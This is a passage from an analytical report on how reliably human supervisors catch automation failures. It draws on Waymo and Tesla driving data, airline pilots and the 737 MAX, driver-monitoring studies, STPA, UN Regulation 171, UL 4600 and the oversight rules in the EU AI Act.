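Teoh and Kidd (2017) compared Google's self-driving cars, which had test drivers on board, with ordinary traffic in Mountain View, California, from 2009 to 2015. Google's cars had 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 6.06 for ordinary traffic. The test fleet had so few crashes that the difference was not statistically significant, but its record suggests that the test drivers did not regularly miss dangerous errors. In most of the crashes, another driver had run into the Google car from behind.

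A paper by Matthew Schwall and colleagues (2020) at Waymo, as Google's project is now called, comes closer to measuring what the test drivers contributed. The company's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained drivers. Whenever a driver took over, Waymo could simulate what would have happened otherwise. According to the simulations, the drivers prevented 29 collisions or other contacts, most of them minor. Another 18 contacts occurred.

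On these figures, the cars had a contact every 340,000 miles with their drivers and would have had one every 130,000 miles without them. In many of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo and the driver could have done little about it, so it would be wrong to conclude that the drivers missed 18 of 47 demands. If they could have prevented four of the 18 contacts, they missed 4 of 33 demands, or 12%. If they could have prevented only one, they missed 1 of 30.

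The simulations are Waymo's own, and the result depends on how they model the other road users. But unlike a crash count, the method includes successful interventions, so Waymo could compare the number of errors its drivers caught with the number they missed, whereas Uber had only an assumption. The paper also shows that trained drivers can be useful without being nearly perfect, since they prevented 29 out of 33 possible collisions, which falls short of the 99% in the "simply controllable" class.

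### Malfunctions that pilots handle

Airline pilots have probably prevented more accidents than any other supervisors of automation. In 2013 a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry published a large review of how pilots use automated systems. It drew partly on reports by trained observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of these flights. The group's first finding was that pilots frequently reduce risks in daily operation and the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so.

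Jon Holbrook and colleagues (2019) at NASA used this figure to show how much the usual statistics leave out. Between 2007 and 2016, commercial jets made about 244 million flights worldwide and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, as people often say, it contributed to about 310. But if pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of flights, they did so about 49 million times, or roughly 157,000 times for every accident involving human error. Safety analysts have studied the accidents far more closely than the managed malfunctions.

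The ratio is a useful corrective, but it isn't a success rate for preventing accidents. Most malfunctions are minor, and many would have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them. Calculating a miss probability would require knowing how many malfunctions were real demands, meaning that the pilots had to act to prevent harm. The table shows how the miss probability varies with that number, under the extreme assumption that all 310 accidents began with a malfunction that the pilots failed to handle.

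| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the pilots | Demands in ten years | Implied miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,900 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 490 | 63% |

The true miss probability must be lower than these figures in each case, because many accidents involving human error start without a malfunction. Beyond that, the NASA calculation does not show whether pilots are excellent or rather poor.

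If one malfunction in 10,000 needs a pilot, replacing pilots with automation would lead to 4,900 accidents unless the automation could also handle those malfunctions. An analyst who looks only at accidents might instead expect the change to eliminate 310 of the 388 accidents. Omitting the pilots' interventions undervalues the pilots and underestimates how capable their replacement has to be.

Some rescues become famous, usually because people were hurt anyway. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack data caused the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch it nose-down twice while it was cruising off Western Australia. The movements injured more than 100 people, but the crew regained control and landed safely. If nobody had been injured, few people outside the airline would have heard of the incident. The cause resembled that of the MAX crashes, although this crew had much more time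 to recover because it was at 37,000 feet.

Airlines have a better chance than carmakers of learning about the less noticeable cases in which people prevent trouble, because aircraft record a great deal of data and pilots can report problems confidentially. But these sources mostly contain events that somebody considered abnormal. A pilot who notices that the automation is about to descend too early and corrects it may have nothing to report. Holbrook and colleagues therefore also interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers about routine work, in which people often avoid trouble by anticipating it.

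It is still unsafe to give a motorist as much credit as an airline crew, which has training, teamwork and written procedures. Even those were not enough for the MAX crews, who faced a failure that nobody had prepared them for. Pilots seem to deserve a good deal of credit for handling familiar malfunctions, but much less for new ones.

### When the supervisor leaves the car

Waymo's driverless taxis show how an automated car performs when no one on board can correct its errors. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared them with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving automated vehicles to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report a scratch to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only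 22% of the incidents involving highly automated vehicles met or possibly met this standard.

The IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. This result is more credible than Waymo's own because the IIHS has no stake in the company, but the IIHS relied on Waymo for some of the mileage data and on written accounts of the incidents.

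An assessor who had expected these cars to crash more often than human drivers once the test drivers left would have overestimated the hazard. The mistake would have been understandable, since the previous decade's evidence came mostly from supervised prototypes and from driver assistance that couldn't detect a stationary truck. The assessor would also have overestimated how much a supervisor in the driving seat could improve the safety of a car this capable, because there would be few collisions left to prevent and a bored supervisor would be less likely to prevent them.

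The school bus violations show the opposite error in the same fleet. Waymo thought it had corrected the problem in November 2025, but most of the violations came later. Driving past a stopped school bus affects the crash rate only if the car hits somebody. An overall crash rate can also hide a hazard that does cause crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, one of them of a particular kind, and an automated fleet has 32 over the same distance, ten of them of that kind. The fleet has 68% fewer crashes overall but ten times as many of that kind.

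Police-reportable crashes are also mostly minor, so the comparison is weak evidence about deaths, and it applies only to Waymo's cars in the places where they drove without anyone on board. Teoh and colleagues give no corresponding rate for cars with a test driver, so nobody can use their result to work out how many crashes those drivers prevented. The result is not evidence about a Tesla with an owner at the wheel, which has different sensors, goes almost anywhere and still needs its supervisor.

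## Measures against the two errors and how well they have worked

A company that has expected too much of its supervisors can try to make them more reliable, assess them more realistically or rely on them less. Most trials test the first approach, usually by measuring where people look or how they respond to reminders, and very few count crashes.

### Monitoring the driver

A driver-monitoring camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a reminder, then adds a sound or vibration, and may finally stop and disable the automation for the rest of the trip.

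Some of the best results come from manually driven trucks. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied an Australian fleet whose cameras detected drowsiness. Alarms in the cab reduced the rate of drowsy episodes by 66% compared with an earlier period without feedback. When the company also contacted drivers after an episode, the reduction was 95%. The study had no control group. In a controlled trial by Jennifer Bell and colleagues (2017), warning lights alone made no significant difference to risky driving, but lights combined with coaching from a manager did. Follow-up by the employer seems to matter at least as much as the camera, so these results may not carry over to private car owners, who have no manager.

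Drivers of partly automated cars adapt to reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot. Between the first week and the fourth, their rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while their rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Around the reminders, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A company that tracked only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming much more attentive.

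Sixteen warnings ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver. The lockouts evidently did not deter that driver, but they did show that the driver was a very unreliable supervisor.

A camera might have monitored drivers' attention better than Autopilot's check of the steering wheel. In a companion study, 29 people each drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Volvo updated the attention reminders during the project, but the people who drove after the update were distracted for over 30% of the time they used the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could not attribute differences between the groups to the software, partly because it had changed how it recruited drivers.

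The IIHS also rates the safeguards. It wants a car to give two kinds of alert within ten seconds of the driver disengaging, and a third kind or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. Seven of the 14 systems it tested did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. None met all its requirements for detecting inattention, though Automotive Fleet reports that Ford's came very close. Ford's BlueCruise also classified the San Antonio driver as attentive while he looked at a screen, so a nearly complete set of features does not guarantee that a driver watches the road.

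There is little evidence on whether stricter monitoring of drivers reduces crashes. Tesla's December 2023 recall added stronger controls on driver attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether they were adequate, because cars that had received them were still crashing. Those crashes do not show whether the crash rate fell. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of crash rates under strict and lenient monitoring.

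Tesla could now compare how attentive drivers are under stricter and looser warnings. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved an update that warns inattentive drivers earlier, while Tesla had recently relaxed its reminders in the United States, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. RDW tested the update and found no negative consequences, but this does not show that drivers pay more attention. Tesla would also have to allow for differences in software and roads between the two countries.

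*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. The 43 cases show that people can fall asleep in these cars, but they don't show how often the monitoring camera wakes someone in time.

Even a perfect gaze monitor would not have flagged most of the Volvo drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it. One alternative is to leave the driver part of the work, as in cooperative steering, where small corrections by the driver do not switch the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The figures come from an online survey of 1,260 owners, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in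 Partial Automation*, so they describe what people say they do, and careful drivers may prefer such cars.

### Second operators, shorter shifts and planted failures

After Tempe, Uber went back to having a second operator, who can catch what the driver misses and discourage phone use. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), however, found that pairs of students were as likely as individuals to miss problems the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2001) found the same tendency in professional airline crews, and neither special training nor prompts to verify the automation's information reduced it.

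A second operator in a test car will often make the same mistake as the first if both look at the same display and trust the same software. The second operator may still help reduce phone use, which is a separate problem, but developers have argued this more than they have measured it. Any company with cameras in its cars could test it by comparing how much its drivers watch the road alone and in pairs.

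Shorter shifts have better experimental support. In Mackworth's wartime research, performance did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. In simulated automated cars, detection fell within the first 20 minutes, so the two-hour limit that Uber adopted after the crash may be too long. But more breaks mean more handovers, and Bainbridge pointed out that operators need time to get a feel for a process before they take charge of it.

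Unlike rest, planted test events address the rarity of failures. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and record the result, and the screener is told afterwards. This keeps targets from becoming rare and lets the employer measure the miss rate. In laboratory searches by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short bursts of frequent targets with feedback restored people's readiness to report the rare targets that followed.

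Similar evidence exists for supervision. In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues (1996), people caught more of the automation's failures after ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session. Bahner and colleagues (2008) let some participants experience failures during training and only warned the others about them. Those who had experienced failures checked the automation more thoroughly, although some still followed it when it was wrong.

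Planted events suit remote operators and others who work from a screen much better than drivers, because a company cannot plant a pedestrian on a public road. It can ask drivers to respond to a harmless signal instead, but that measures their response to the signal, not to a hazard, and they will soon learn to tell the two apart.

### Testing what people are supposed to do

An assessor can test an assumed response by staging the failure with people like those who will use the system. Carmakers already have a procedure for this in RESPONSE 3, a European code of practice for driver assistance that ISO 26262 cites. It suggests testing 20 drivers in each scenario. If all 20 cope, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would, because the chance of 20 successes at a true rate of 85% is about 4% (0.85²⁰).

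ISO 26262 accepts this result in support of a C2 rating, although the guide figure for C2 is 90%. Showing 90% with the same confidence requires testing 29 drivers without a failure. According to the standard, a test for C1 may not be feasible because it would need so many people. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 300. Manufacturers are therefore least likely to test the class that gives the driver the most credit.

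A small test is still likely to reveal a serious flaw. If a design causes one driver in ten to fail, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 test drivers will fail. Testers learn less if their participants are unusually skilled or know what is coming, as in Boeing's simulator. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry group, has since published a method for choosing representative pilots, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). The method is too new for anyone to have shown that tests based on it predict pilots' behaviour better.

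A stricter policy is to credit supervisors only with what tests support. An assessor would start by assuming that the supervisor always misses the hazard and lower the miss probability only as results came in. For the obstacle in the Volvo experiments, the assessor could lower it to 39%, the upper end of the confidence interval. The nuclear industry is moving in this direction by collecting results from operators' simulator training in the SACADA database, so that analysts can replace some of their judgements with counts.

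The policy would clearly prevent the largest overestimates, but there is no before-and-after comparison to show that it makes systems safer. It would also prevent assessors from giving credit for capable supervisors whom nobody had tested. A plant that stopped relying on a good operator might install an automatic shutdown that trips needlessly, and restarting a plant has its own dangers.

### STPA, worked through for a stopped car

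Testing a response to a situation helps only if the analyst has thought of that situation. Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use its four steps to look for situations in which people and machines control a process unsafely even though nothing has broken.

A hypothetical Level 2 car follows moving traffic but, when travelling above 65 mph, does not brake for stationary vehicles. The analyst first states the loss to prevent (an injury) and the hazard that could lead to it (the car is too close to a stationary vehicle to stop). The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The driver can brake, steer and switch the automation on or off, and learns what the automation is doing from the car's movement and a display. The automation controls speed and steering. The manufacturer influences both the driver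 and the automation by setting the 65 mph threshold, writing the manual and choosing when the car warns the driver.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA specifies four possibilities: someone does not give the command, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. In the fourth step, the analyst asks why that might happen. The table shows this step for the driver's braking.

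| Unsafe braking | Situation | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driver does not brake | A stationary car is ahead | The automation has slowed for moving cars all day, so the driver expects it to slow now |
| Driver brakes unnecessarily | A car is parked on the shoulder and a truck is close behind | The display does not show whether the automation considers the parked car an obstacle |
| Driver brakes too late | A stationary car is ahead | The driver waits to see whether the automation will brake |
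| Driver releases the brake too soon | The car is slowing but still closing in | The driver thinks the automation will continue braking, but pressing the pedal has switched it off |

Each reason suggests a requirement, such as limiting the system to 65 mph or having the car tell the driver when it no longer brakes for stationary vehicles. No component fails in any row, so an analyst who considered only malfunctions would have found none of these reasons. The first and third rows also replace the assumption that "the driver will brake" with reasons why an attentive driver might not.

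STPA does not estimate how likely the supervisor is to miss a problem, so an analyst who completes it can still set that probability too low. It is uncertain whether STPA finds more hazards than older methods. Leveson reports a test by an American electricity research institute in which several teams analysed a nuclear plant's cooling system with different methods, and only the STPA team found a scenario that had already occurred at a plant. But Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision avoidance system and found similar results. In the mining workshops of Hassall and colleagues, participants also got much the same information from STPA as from the other methods. Nobody has shown that products analysed with STPA have fewer accidents.

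### Independent review and tracking assumptions

Reviewers from outside a project have less reason to accept a convenient assumption. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Claims Journal's *FAA's Assumptions in Boeing 737 Max Approval Faulted by Experts* (2020) reports that a separate panel appointed by the US Department of Transportation criticised decades-old assumptions about pilots and called for more rigorous safety assessments.

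Both groups worked after the accidents, when everyone knew which assumption had failed, so their work does not show that reviewers would have objected beforehand. The seven teams that assessed the ammonia plant are better evidence. Their estimates differed so much that a company with a second opinion would at least have learned how uncertain its own estimate was. Reviewers also need access to the safety documents. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep secret the safety file behind its system's approval in Europe, so outside researchers cannot examine the assumptions about drivers in it.

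Tracking is the cheapest of these measures because many systems already record the data. The assessor chooses an indicator for each important assumption and a threshold that triggers a revision. For example, if an assessment assumes that drivers look away from the road 10% of the time and cameras in the first thousand cars show 30%, the company has to revise the assessment without waiting for a crash. Uber's 18 phone violations and Boeing's 27 reports of stick shaker activations were warnings of this kind, but neither company seems to have connected them to an assumption.

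The case for tracking still rests on examples. It depends on choosing an indicator that drivers cannot satisfy by habit, as the escalated warnings in the Autopilot study showed.

### Depending less on the supervisor

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is the strongest for any measure here because it comes from crash records. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports that their claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower, and that BMW's system reduced such claims by 13%. Claims fell less than crashes because many are for low-speed bumps that these systems do little to prevent.

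Adding partial automation to emergency braking brought no clear further benefit. Using police-reported crashes from 17 states, IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had lower crash rates on motorways, but also on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it, so something else about those cars or their owners may explain the difference. With emergency braking, the driver still does the driving, which probably helps. The system acts only after the driver has failed to, and it gives them nothing new to monitor.

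Jessica Cicchino (2022) found that emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced crashes with pedestrians by about a quarter, but found no effect on unlit roads at night. All these figures come from cars with a human driver. If an automated car's emergency brake uses the same camera as its steering, glare or darkness may make both fail at once.

A safe stop protects against a supervisor who has stopped responding. The car slows down, switches on its hazard lights and moves out of traffic if it can. The stop helps only if the car detects that the supervisor is unavailable, so it would not have helped the Volvo drivers who were looking at the obstacle. A stationary car is also a hazard, as when two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in 2025. There is no good count of how many crashes safe stops prevent or cause.

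The remaining measure is to automate the whole task in an area small enough for the automation to handle. Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that this can work for one company in the places it chose. The main objection is that people remain part of the system, as the wrong answer from Waymo's remote agent in Austin showed. A company that removes the driver still has to assess the remote staff, and it can no longer count on anyone to catch the hazards left out of its risk assessment.

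### What the FAA has changed

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared both angle-of-attack sensors, activated only once per event, and never moved the stabiliser further than pilots could counter with the control column. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review treats how crews recognise and respond to a failure as a separate safety issue. The redesign made safety depend less on the crew's response, which is a more certain remedy than estimating that response more accurately.

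Congress later required further changes to the MAX's alerts. According to a 2025 FAA notice, they include a synthetic angle-of-attack signal and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. The crew of flight 610 had no easy way to stop a false stall warning that lasted the whole flight.

Progress on the NTSB's request for better ways to test assumptions about pilots has been slower. In February 2021 the FAA said it was fully committed to addressing all the recommendations of the expert reviews, and listed system safety and human factors among ten areas of work (FAA, 2021). *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) is part of the research it commissioned. The manufacturers' association, GAMA, reviewed the same recommendations and named pilot response time and assumptions about crews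 among its twelve main topics (GAMA, 2023). It followed this in December 2024 with a method for predicting crew errors, according to its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*.

The FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024, but it deals mainly with equipment failures. Manufacturers now have better methods for questioning their assumptions about pilots, but no FAA rule seems to require them to measure how often ordinary crews miss a failure before relying on the crew's response in a safety assessment.

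### What UN Regulation 171 asks of a driver

Many countries outside North America approve new car models under regulations they negotiate at the United Nations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 driver assistance, and its original version took effect in September 2024. Its introduction contains much of Bainbridge's argument: the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust it and supervise it less.

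The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. These are the latest times at which it may react to a driver who keeps looking away:

| Seconds looking away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 | Request to look at the road |
| 8 | Stronger request with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Instruction to take control |
| 18 | Start of an automatic stop |

A car at 130 km/h covers 180 metres before the first warning and 650 metres before it has to begin stopping. As in Ford's system, a glance of 0.2 seconds can count as looking back at the road, but manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who look away repeatedly. Depending on the strategy, this requirement could have addressed the weakness in San Antonio. The regulation also requires automatic emergency braking and forbids the assistance system from switching it off, which would have ruled out Uber's arrangement.

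The rules on the driver's actual performance are much weaker. Manufacturers must keep the system's actions "controllable", which the regulation defines by the probability of avoiding harm, but it sets no minimum probability. Where the car might not obey every national traffic rule, the introduction says the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". It also says that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is thinking about something else.

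Manufacturers must report serious crashes, distances driven and automatic stops at least once a year. They need not report the occasions on which a driver prevented a crash, so authorities cannot calculate a miss probability from the required data.

A second series of amendments has since allowed the system to start manoeuvres itself in more places and to stop asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, in exchange for stronger monitoring, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes. When a working group discussed the amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the official in charge replied that the new versions added uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair said the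 group would welcome safety data.

That did not answer the question, although the European Commission had presented studies of controllability and drivers' reactions in July 2025, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* records. The amendments passed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. A further proposal, to allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways, was due for a vote in November.

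The Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's supervised self-driving software in April 2026 after 18 months of tests, and said that "proper use" of it makes a positive contribution to road safety (quoted in CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*). That statement applies to drivers who supervise the car as instructed, but a risk assessment needs to cover how buyers will actually supervise it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that the whole EU might accept hands-off driving because of a single national approval. Ten more countries had recognised the approval by November. An EU-wide vote was possible on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

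### UL 4600 and systems without a supervisor

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It requires the developer to argue in a safety case that the product is safe, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. The standard contains long lists of hazards and mistakes, and the safety case must address each one or give a reason for leaving it out. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The developer must also attach indicators to the claims in the safety case and revise it when data from service contradict those claims.

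The standard covers most of the measures for better assessment, but it is voluntary and deals with products that operate without human supervision. The UN regulation on driverless systems, which countries adopted on June 24, 2026, also rests on a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Rule-makers have thus asked for the most explicit argument where no supervisor is present and accepted more on trust where there is one. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the driverless rules but warned against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

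No published study shows that products with a UL 4600 safety case have fewer accidents or that their developers find more hazards. Developers can also end up using a safety case to justify a decision they have already made, which is the main reason for having an outsider assess it.

### Article 14 and Green's objection to human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for a much wider range of systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. Providers must design these high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. For most remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters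 because pairs helped little in the automation experiments.

An EU amending law in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars, aircraft and trains come under their own legislation, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

The article requires oversight to be effective but does not specify how a provider should demonstrate this. It sets no minimum detection rate and does not require testing overseers with planted errors. A provider could supply a clear display, a manual and a stop button without learning how often people notice a wrong output.

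In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He argues that the policies can also do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and shift responsibility to front-line workers. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

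In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that lawmakers often add a person to automated systems carelessly, but point out that correcting errors is only one possible purpose. A person may also be there to explain a decision, slow the process down or treat someone with dignity, and could do that well while being poor at spotting mistakes. This is a good defence of a human in a benefits office, but a much weaker one of a test driver, whose only purpose is to prevent a crash.

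Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable and wants institutions to plan for it, much as democracies limit the power of officials who are not fully trusted. He would keep human oversight but have others check the overseers. Like Green, he would stop treating the presence of a human as proof of safety.

Green's evidence comes largely from judges, officials and volunteers who received advice from software. It does not show that all supervision fails, and Waymo's test drivers and airline crews have prevented accidents. Developers may also be unable to provide full evidence in advance, because it takes so many tests to show that supervisors rarely miss a failure. But a regulator could ask for a realistic test with 30 people, which would almost always reveal the problem if supervisors miss a quarter of failures.
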